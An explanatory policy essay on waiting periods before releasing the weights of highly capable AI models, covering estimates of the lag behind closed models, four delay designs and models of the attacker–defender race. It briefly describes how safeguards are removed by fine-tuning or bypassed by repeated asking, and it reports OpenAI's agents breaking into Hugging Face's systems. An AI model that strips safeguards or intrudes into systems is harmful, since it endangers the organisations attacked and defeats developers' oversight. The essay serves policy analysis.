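# Waiting periods before the open release of highly capable AI models

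## Open weights, the lag behind closed models, and what a waiting period is

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that finds flaws in software better than any model the public can download. Software firms and hospitals could use it to fix their systems, and criminals could use it to break into them. The laboratory plans to publish the model's weights, the file that would let anyone run it, and must decide when to do so.

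A waiting period is a delay, imposed or promised for safety, between a model being ready for use and its weights becoming public. Some developers, researchers and governments want the most capable models to go through one, because nobody can take weights back once they are public. Others think the wait does more harm than good, because it keeps a useful tool from people who have done nothing wrong and may not stop a criminal who can get a similar tool elsewhere. Judging between these views requires knowing what publication changes and how far downloadable models already trail the best closed ones.

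### What publishing the weights changes

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes the weights as encoding what the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

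Most people use AI models through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's servers and users send requests through a website or program and receive only the answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options on a scale from no outside access, through several kinds of hosted access, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights, data and code with no limits on use. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says. Few open-weight models are open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires a data recipe. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none that included one. A model is harder to study without its data recipe, but people can still run or retrain it,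 so a waiting period is concerned with the weights.

If a provider learns that its hosted model helps people write malicious code, it can change the model for every user or shut it off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do this to the copies people have downloaded. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete them, which Bengio and colleagues count as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but anyone who kept a copy can still pass it on. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. However, NTIA, which gives that example, also notes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which makes a legal demand to take one down more likely to work.

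The provider of a hosted model can also see what people do with it. In a comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. OpenAI makes much of its money from hosted access, so it has a reason to emphasize this example, but it is hard to dispute that users can avoid a provider's monitoring by running a model themselves.

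Safeguards are much easier to remove or bypass in open models than in hosted ones. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the effect of that training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can train the model further, or fine-tune it, on examples in which it complies until it stops refusing. Fine-tuning takes far less money and skill than building a model from nothing. Other protections, such as filters that check requests and answers and bans on abusive accounts, sit outside the model, and a person running it at home can leave them out. Hosted models' safeguards can also fail. Users trick the models with cleverly worded prompts, and NTIA notes that fine-tuning through a provider's own interface can weaken refusals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that safeguards barely hindered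 the institute's tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects against hostile fine-tuning better than adding defences after training, because the model has less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found it ten times as effective, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They also report that the real-world effectiveness of all these methods remains uncertain.

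### What openness gives

A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can use it without sending patient records to an outside company. A firm that builds on downloaded weights has a model that no provider can change or discontinue. AISI lists both benefits and adds that some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, need access to the weights.

Open weights help most where money is short. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so most countries, universities and small firms can only rent a model or build on weights that others have published. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt open models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes, and warn that without open weights, poorer regions risk missing out on AI's benefits. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without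 a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. Open weights also let more outsiders look for a model's faults, though they may not find them.

AISI ran open and closed models through a long simulated attack on a company network. A run cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai), and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Lower prices also help both attackers and defenders, such as a defender who wants to search a large body of old code for flaws.

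When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The disagreement is partly about how quickly each side can respond, and a waiting period is meant to give defenders such as hospitals more time.

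However, having a model's weights does not guarantee being able to run it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it lists 64 or more specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on a widely used index. The benefits of releasing the largest models therefore go first to organisations that have a data centre or can afford to rent one, and the same is true, to some extent, of the dangers.

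### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-weight lag is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from two to seven months, mostly because people measure different things.

The most carefully documented estimate of the lag comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This standard favours open models, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and treated the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch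 AI required the open model's own score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. An earlier count, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months.

Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from third-party hosts, which may serve degraded versions.

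Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, published its autumn report, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), on 30 November. According to the Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告*, 2026), the leading open models reach similar scores two to five months after closed ones. That range comes from AI World, a composite leaderboard, so it describes general ability on a mixture of tests. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using a measure from the research non-profit METR, the length of task (in a human expert's working time) that a model completes half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called its report partly advocacy, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

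The lag between open and closed models depends on the day it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open release and counted back to the first public closed model with an equal score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December because no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a stronger open model. It also depends on which country's models are counted. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind on 3 December.

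For the laboratory with the flaw-finding model, the relevant lag is in hacking skill, not general ability. In July 2026 AISI measured that lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and taking programs apart to see how they work. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. The simulated networks have no active defenders, unlike well-guarded real ones. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer networks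 than tasks. It also thinks its tests slightly underrate the open models, which it did not push to their limit.

Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 matched the level closed models had reached before those jumps, and AISI declined to predict when an open model would match the two April models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release but was still well below the best closed American models. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months on its page *Open-weight models*, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their two figures cannot establish that the gap has widened. A wider gap would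 be expected, however, if open developers had not yet matched the April models.

Forecasts of the lag are even less reliable. In late 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed an estimate that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could fall nine months behind. It attributed this to tighter American limits on chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Mozilla's fit suggests instead that the lag is shrinking, with the task length of open models doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. Neither trend has lasted long enough to be a sound basis for planning.

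Today's open models can do harm even if they lag closed models by half a year. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in the code but had not yet reached users' machines. The relevant risk for the laboratory's decision is therefore marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

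### What a waiting period adds

The lag exists because closed laboratories reach most capabilities first and open developers need time to catch up, not because any rule requires it. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before anyone can download a model with the same capabilities. A waiting period is meant to lengthen that time or make better use of it.

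A waiting period lengthens defenders' head start by the length of the wait or the time until the next equal open release, whichever is shorter. Suppose a closed model reached the laboratory's level of flaw-finding in January and the laboratory's own model is ready in May. If the laboratory publishes at once, defenders have had four months. If it waits three months, they get seven, provided that nobody else publishes an equal model before August. If a rival does so in June, the wait has added only one month. A rival's release is one substitute, meaning another route to the same capability. Stolen weights are another, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. The drawback of waiting is that a hospital that wants to keep its records in-house has to use a weaker model in the meantime.

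A separate aim is to make use of the time, and a short wait can serve it. OpenAI compared giving defenders early warning to "responsible disclosure", the practice in which security researchers hold back news of a flaw until others have had time to fix it. In a defender window, chosen defenders use the model itself before the public can download it.

Waiting periods take four main forms. Under a fixed delay, the developer releases the weights a set time after the model is ready. In a closed deployment period, the public uses the model through hosted access while the weights stay private. Under a pre-release review, the weights are withheld until a government or an independent body finishes examining the model. Under a conditional commitment, a developer publicly promises to withhold the weights if a stated risk condition is met.

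A developer can impose any of these on itself, and several developers can agree on one. A government can require a wait by law or ask for one. Hosting sites could refuse to list a model's files until a set date, but the developer could still publish them elsewhere.

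## The forms a delay can take and who has proposed them

The four forms differ most in what ends the wait: a date, the developer's satisfaction with what it has seen of the model in use, a reviewer's finding, or a change in conditions. For the laboratory with the flaw-finding model, the form of delay determines whether anyone must check that hospitals and software firms have fixed any flaws before it releases the weights.

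### A fixed clock

Under a fixed delay, the developer finishes the model, sets or accepts a release date, warns defenders, and publishes the weights on that date. The idea comes from responsible disclosure, under which a software maker gets a set time to fix a flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, gives the industry norm as 90 days, sometimes with 30 more. The period has to be long enough for the maker to write a fix and short enough to make it hurry. When Google found a practical attack on SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it announced the result but withheld the details needed to repeat it, giving everyone 90 days to stop using SHA-1.

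A fixed date is practical because anyone can check whether the developer kept to it, nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is, and firms that want to build on the weights can plan. It also puts some pressure on defenders, though less than a deadline does in software, where the maker can fix its own product. A model that finds flaws in all kinds of software would leave thousands of organisations with work to do, and many of them would not know about the deadline.

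A fixed release date can also arrive before defenders are ready. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives an example in which chosen defenders need two years on average to put protections in place, while capable attackers need three months on average to find a substitute for the model. A one-year wait then gives the defenders an 11% chance of finishing before the attackers do, and even an unlimited wait would leave that chance at about 11%. Commey therefore recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested patches, coverage of the open-source components that other software depends on, and help for organisations that could not otherwise install fixes.

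*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models (2025)* proposes requiring laboratories to publish small versions of their leading models after a fixed lag, so that outsiders can study them. It would enforce this through existing laws such as the US Export Control Reform Act. The plan would mainly increase openness, and the lag is meant to address security concerns.

### Closed deployment first

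In one form of delay, the developer first offers hosted access, watches how people use and misuse the model, tightens its safeguards, and publishes the weights once it is satisfied. Unlike under a plain fixed delay, most users can use the model from the first day, and the provider can still shut it off before the weights are out. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan to move from monitored access to open weights as the evidence allows, according to SmarterX.

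However, that evidence comes from a model running behind filters and monitoring, so it reveals little about what people could do with a retrained copy. A few months without incident on the provider's servers might mean that the model is harmless, or that the people with the worst intentions stayed away because they expected the provider to be watching.

The developer also has a conflict of interest in deciding how long to wait. Commey points out that hosted access protects a company's subscription income, usage data and control of its platform whether or not the wait makes anyone safer, so the company has a reason to prolong it. A developer that profits from wide adoption has the opposite incentive, and may publish early because other people will bear most of the harm from misuse.

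Attackers can use hosted access too, unless the provider catches them. *The Oracle's Gambit* uses a game to help explain why this matters. A defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while an attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack, or work backwards from a shipped patch. If both sides get the same stronger model, both speed up, but the attacker still tends to finish sooner. In the paper's simulation, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 as the shared model improved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and defenders ended up barely better off. When only defenders had Mythos Preview and attackers had the model before it, the frequency fell to 0.26.

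The estimated sizes of these effects are not very reliable, because Landolt and colleagues estimated each model's skill by asking another model, GPT-5.1, to play a panel of five security experts. They also built the attacker's shorter route into the game as an assumption, so the game cannot confirm it. Still, the reasoning suggests that a closed deployment period protects defenders better if it begins with a defender window.

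Anthropic ran an early-access window for defenders, Project Glasswing, for Mythos Preview. Mozilla used its access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with the previous model. The programme showed what defenders can do with a head start, but because Mythos Preview is a closed model, it did not test what would happen once anyone could download the weights. *The Glasswing Standard*, a proposal named after the programme, would put a small "speed-bump" before releases by the major laboratories without slowing their development of new models.

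### A pre-release review

In a pre-release review, the developer gives the finished model to a government body or independent evaluators, who test it, try to remove its safeguards and report what they find. The reviewer may have to give permission before release, or it may only advise, leaving the developer free to release the model regardless of the findings.

A review can end quickly for a harmless model, and it lets someone who does not profit from the release judge the risk. It can also apply the same test to every developer. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes a case where there was no such review. Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 model as carrying a potentially high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks after an update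 in May 2025. As Özcan et al. acknowledge, general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest, but no outside body was responsible for checking.

The main difficulty is that much of what a review would require does not exist yet. In 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for governing the most advanced models, and Anthropic followed eight days later with a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, found that the company had specified preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Without agreed thresholds, a reviewer can clear every model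 or delay one indefinitely, and the developer has no standard to appeal to.

People also disagree about whether open models should face stricter or lighter review, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question as open. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the idea that Meta, having tested Muse Spark 1.1, could skip testing version 1.2 because it planned to publish that version's weights. That seems right, since nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights.

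### Withholding until a condition changes

In this form of delay, the developer names a danger and the defence that would make release acceptable, then keeps the weights private until that defence exists. The developer sets no release date, so if nobody can build the defence, the weights stay private permanently.

An early proposal of this kind, made when Meta's Llama 2 was a leading open model, adapted the rules for disclosing software flaws. Testers would first look for serious new harms, using everything a future misuser would have, including fine-tuning and access to the best closed models. They would then tell the people who could defend against those harms. The developer would work with these defenders, for example by making good phishing detectors freely available or getting companies that make DNA to screen their orders, and could publish the model only once society could withstand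 everyone having it. A developer that published early would be treated like a hacker who releases an attack without warning, and might be liable for the damage.

The proposal gives sensible results at both extremes. Llama 2 seemed to add no serious new danger, so there was nothing to fix and Meta could release it immediately. A model that could cause a catastrophe nobody knew how to prevent would never be released. If fears about open models turn out to be exaggerated, the scheme adds little burden beyond the testing.

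Unlike standard software practice, this proposal sets no deadline, so if a defence takes ten years, the developer waits ten years. Defenders therefore lose their reason to hurry, and the proposer suggested that governments fine companies that act too slowly. The proposer, who only half endorsed the plan, worried more that testers would miss dangers that millions of users would later find, or that a future closed model could be combined with the released one in an attack that neither would make possible alone.

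A critic replied that the plan assumes the world is easy to protect. The critic predicted that developers who badly want to publish will produce a defence plan that looks adequate, such as a four-year biodefence programme, and push for release after four years even though the programme is plainly not in place. The critic took the 90 days in the SHA-1 case as a sign of this kind of thinking. That is a little unfair, because the 90 days belonged to the example and the plan itself rules out deadlines. But the worry still applies, because the proposal doesn't say who would certify that the defence is ready. With a weak or sympathetic certifier, the condition can become a deadline in practice, and the model can be released before anyone has built the defence.

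Withholding a model also becomes less effective over time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, separates the goal of tracking the most advanced models from the goal of keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of the wrong hands. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. What once took a world-class computing cluster often takes only a good gaming chip within a couple of years. Holding back one model therefore does not hold back the ability for long, and a government determined to do so would have to police more and more people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a related comparison with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of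 diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. That effort was workable to some degree because bombs depend on enriched uranium, which is a physical bottleneck. Model weights have no such bottleneck because they are a file.

Toner would instead treat the gap between the first dangerous model and its widely available equivalents as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which to strengthen defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI (2024)* similarly calls for more work on adaptation alongside changes to the models themselves. On this view, withholding a model is useful if people use the time to adapt, and attaching a condition to its release is one way to make sure they do.

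### The designs side by side

| Design | What makes a model wait | Who decides on release | What ends the wait | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clock | A rule or promise covering a class of models | Whoever set the date | The date | Weights come out even if defences are unfinished |
| Closed deployment first | The developer's view that the model needs a trial in use | Usually the developer | The developer is satisfied with the evidence from hosted use | Hosted use reveals little about altered copies |
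| Pre-release review | A law or agreement covering models above a threshold | The reviewer, or the developer after hearing the reviewer | A finding or permission | Thresholds and testing bodies are largely missing |
| Withholding until a condition changes | A test that finds a danger without an adequate defence | The developer or an outside certifier | The defence is in place | The wait may never end, or weak certification may end it too soon |

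Commey also compared release policies in a computer model, although they do not exactly match these four designs. Commey tested them under 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen assumptions, such as how fast attackers find substitutes and how much casual misuse a release would bring. Immediate publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender window followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent hosted access in 18.3%, and immediate publication with few restrictions in 6.8%.

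These percentages describe the assumptions Commey tried, not the odds that a policy is right. When Commey widened the ranges, permanent hosted access rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded publication at 33.4%. The conditions that favored each policy are more useful than the totals. Hosted access did best where casual misuse was severe and capable attackers were slow to find another route. Safeguarded publication did best where misuse was moderate and many independent defenders could use the weights. The defender window tended to win where misuse was high but wide access was still valuable enough to justify eventual release. A laboratory that doesn't know which of these situations it is in can't use Commey's model to choose a policy.

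### Different rules for different models

*Beyond the Binary* proposes varying access according to a model's risk and scientific value. Government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology and infrastructure to set risk thresholds and testing methods. Most models would stay open. A model that crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value would go to verified researchers, much as the UK Biobank lets approved scientists use its medical data. Other researchers could use a sandbox, where they could experiment with the model without holding its weights. Some models might never be safe to open.

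Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put the test more plainly in a shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Reviewers would ask whether a model can be released safely under current conditions and, if it can't, what further safeguards would make it safe. The wait ends when better safeguards or stronger defences move the model into an open tier, so the scheme combines a pre-release review with a condition for release.

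Özcan and colleagues do not say where the thresholds lie, and they expect formal international standards to arrive too slowly. In the meantime they would rely on safety institutes, though by their own account the institutes' priorities already differ. Britain's concentrated on the most advanced models and Singapore's on particular applications. Verified downloads add another risk, because a single approved researcher could release the model by leaking the file.

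*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs (2025)* proposes restricting parts of a model rather than groups of users. It argues that restrictions should be the exception and should cover only specific skills that tests have demonstrated, such as reliably writing attacks on critical flaws. Developers could release the core weights openly and keep the most sensitive parts under licence, with checks on who was asking for them. A hospital that wants a general assistant could then use the core model without a licence. But anyone with the core weights can train them further, so licensing would protect the sensitive parts only for as long as they are expensive to recreate.

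### "Precautionary friction" and the case for openness

In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, Brooks (2025) objects to most of these ideas. Brooks criticizes researchers' calls for "enforced gaps", or "precautionary friction", between closed and open releases. Brooks is a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and formerly ran public policy for Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion.

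Toner's post uses "precautionary friction" for something milder, the lag that already exists between closed and open models. Toner thinks this lag is valuable and supports limited efforts to lengthen it, but does not propose a fixed gap. A paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which Toner criticises, is closer to the position Brooks attacks. It proposes tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that could be catastrophically misused, and building in safeguards, all without an end date. Toner adds that many other supporters of "nonproliferation", if pressed, turn out to mean delaying open releases by a year or two.

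Brooks argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Brooks thinks the evidence falls well short of that standard. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found it unclear whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and Brooks judged that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Brooks also argues that keeping open models behind closed ones would leave workers, small firms and public agencies renting essential tools from a few companies, which the article calls "digital feudalism".

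The evidence on hacking has changed since August 2025. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated network break-ins from start to finish, and GLM-5.3, an open model, has since turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. "Negligible" no longer seems the right word. But these are test results, and Commey lists the harm done by attackers whom only a public release would enable among the quantities that remain unmeasured. Brooks could therefore fairly reply that confident evidence of marginal risk is still missing.

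The standard of proof is harder to defend. Brooks notes that we wouldn't accept limits on groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm. But a regulator can recall food and a utility can cut off power, whereas Brooks acknowledges that a developer that finds a dangerous ability after publishing a model may have no way to withdraw it. If the best evidence of danger tends to appear after release, a rule that demands it beforehand will usually favour release. Waiting unnecessarily is a much smaller mistake than releasing a dangerous model, provided the wait is short.

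The charge of feudalism is a serious objection to withholding weights indefinitely, but it is much weaker against a short delay. A three-month wait would leave the hospital with a model three months older than it might have had. However, a rule that applied to every new model would keep open users three months further behind permanently, which might hurt a small firm competing with a closed provider's own products.

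The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives Brooks some support. The company's responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried leading models through commercial services, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The responders then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and no sensitive material went to an outside provider. But GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by months, so the episode is better evidence for having capable open models available than for releasing them without delay. Commey suggests two other remedies: a vetted private copy for emergency responders, and a mode in which providers accept such requests from responders they have identified.

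Brooks wants developers to check their models before publishing them. If necessary, Brooks would have governments require an outside evaluation before release, a written justification for the decision, and sharing of the findings with bodies such as CAISI and AISI. The developer would still decide whether to release the model. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Both would have the flaw-finding model tested before its weights were released, but if the tests were inconclusive, Brooks would let the laboratory publish, while Özcan and colleagues would have it wait.

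### Designs in use and designs on paper

Most open releases have involved little or no waiting. Commey compared the dates of five. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the models, while OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days after announcing the model in 2019. Moonshot offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. A closed deployment period would also put hosted access first, but Commey gives no safety reason for the gap, and eleven days is little time to learn from misuse.

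A model published on the day it launches may already have been delayed for the developer's own review. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed gpt-oss for more safety testing, in which it trained the model to carry out malicious tasks. It decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available, and released it. As Özcan and colleagues point out, nobody outside the company oversaw the decision, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

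Outside reviews have begun, at least for closed models. The US government has a framework for overseeing how companies reduce the risks of their most capable models. Tech Policy Press calls it voluntary in name only because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. Defender windows have also been tried with closed models, in Project Glasswing. Developers mostly withhold models, or promise to, at their own discretion. According to Brooks, Meta cited "novel safety concerns" in 2025 when it suggested that it might keep its strongest future models closed. It later planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

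The more demanding designs are still only proposals. They include the tiered scheme, the compulsory lag for small "analog" models, and the rule that a developer must wait until an independent certifier finds society's defences ready.

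## How long the delay should be and whom it slows

During a waiting period, the laboratory gives its flaw-finding model to chosen defenders, who must find the flaws, write and test fixes, and get them installed at hospitals and everywhere else. They need to finish before an adversary gets a comparable model some other way and before the laboratory publishes the weights. The right length therefore depends on how fast defenders work and how fast adversaries find a substitute. Nobody has good measurements of either speed, so researchers have studied the problem with mathematical models, starting with one about ordinary software flaws.

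### The deadline in software

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models how long a planner acting in the public interest should keep a software flaw secret while the software's maker fixes it. The planner sets the secrecy period, taking everyone's losses into account, and the maker then decides when to release the patch. The maker typically releases it later than would be best for society, presumably because its customers bear much of the damage from an attack. The planner responds by shortening the secrecy period to hurry the maker, and sometimes the patch comes out on the day the period ends.

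When Arora, Telang and Xu let the maker in their model choose the quality of its patch, a longer period did not always lead to a better patch. If users in the model can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the faulty feature, the planner can set an even shorter deadline. However, users who protect themselves this way can leave everyone else worse off.

Canann (2019), in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, added a hacker who searches for flaws and users who decide whether an update is worth installing. Releasing an update reveals the flaw it fixes. Canann found that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. If it takes a lot of effort, the update may reveal a flaw the hacker would not otherwise have found.

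AI makes software flaws easier to find, so keeping a flaw secret protects people less. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders' remaining head start is having a better model than attackers have. The laboratory that controls the model, rather than the software maker that controls the patch, then decides how long that head start lasts.

### Whom a wait slows

Commey begins with a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and asks which release policy would be best for society. Three groups could use the model:

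- Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, can look for another route if the laboratory withholds the model.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and mostly attack when access is easy.
- Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers and organisations that could use the model to protect themselves and others.

In Commey's simulation, a laboratory chooses among four policies, ranging from permanent controlled access (hosted access only) to immediate publication with few restrictions. Sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards, so they gain as much from immediate publication with safeguards as without them. The safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse in Commey's starting example, but they also make the model 13% less useful for defence.

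Commey assumes that if the laboratory withholds the model, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group's rate is constant, so its chance of success in the next week is the same however long it has been looking. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for the adversaries and 0.70 for the defenders, which give average searches of 1.05 and 1.43 years.

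If a group has several independent routes to a capable model, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose that stealing the weights would take four years on average and waiting for a rival's release would take two. The rates are 0.25 and 0.5 a year, so the combined rate is 0.75 and the average wait falls to 16 months. A rival's model might replace only part of what the laboratory withheld, though, if it finds software flaws just as well but cannot break into a network unaided.

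Commey then calculates how long each group can use the capability while the laboratory withholds its own model, counting later years less than earlier ones. If the group's rate is s and the discount rate (how quickly the value of future years shrinks) is r, this discounted time is s/(r(s + r)). With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, a group that had the model from the first day would get 2.86 discounted years of use. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90.

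Restriction therefore gives the adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than the defenders do, which Commey calls "access inversion". Restriction can still slow the adversaries. In this example it cuts their discounted time with the capability by about 27%, but it cuts the defenders' time by about 33%. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends on how much harm the adversaries would have done and how much protection the defenders would have built.

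The result also leaves out the opportunists. After one year, the sophisticated adversaries still have a 39% chance of lacking a substitute, and the defenders a 50% chance. Opportunists with no other route would almost certainly still lack one, so publishing the weights would give them the most new capability, and a waiting period would slow them the most.

However, this depends on rivals not publishing a comparable model. If one does, the opportunist can download it on the same day as everyone else. Commey treats the groups' searches as independent, so the calculation leaves out events that help them all at once. Open models have been trailing closed ones by months, so such an event is likely. A lasting difference between the groups would have to come from routes that only some can use, such as theft, illicit accounts, or enough computing power to run a very large model.

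A waiting period can also slow adversaries more than defenders, as its supporters want. Commey gives an example in which defenders find substitutes after eight months on average and sophisticated adversaries after five years. After one year, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders, because the defenders probably already have a substitute.

At the other extreme, a state may already have an equally capable model. Withholding the laboratory's model would not weaken that state, but it could deprive hospitals of a useful defence. Withholding would still make sense if it prevented enough casual misuse or avoided a large enough permanent risk. Between these extremes, Commey shows in a simplified version of the theoretical model that the case for publication always grows stronger the faster a state can obtain a substitute. There may be a speed at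 which publication becomes the better choice, but if casual misuse is severe enough, withholding is better at every speed.

### The odds that a defender window works

Commey's formula for a defender window gives the chance that chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Let m be the rate at which the defenders finish deploying protection, s the rate at which the adversaries find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The chance is

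m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The fraction m/(m + s) is the defenders' chance of beating the adversaries if the race has no end date. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes by the end of the window. Their product is the chance that the defenders finish first, within the window.

Commey's illustrative value for m is 2.5 a year, so defenders take just under five months on average. The table applies the formula to Commey's adversary rate of 0.95 and to a faster rate of 3, at which adversaries take an average of four months to find a substitute. It also gives the chance that the adversaries win the race and the chance that neither side finishes before the weights come out, under the same assumptions. Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.

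| Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Window | Defenders finish first | Adversaries finish first | Neither finishes before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 years (s = 0.95) | 30 days | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 1.05 years (s = 0.95) | 90 days | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 1.05 years (s = 0.95) | One year | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
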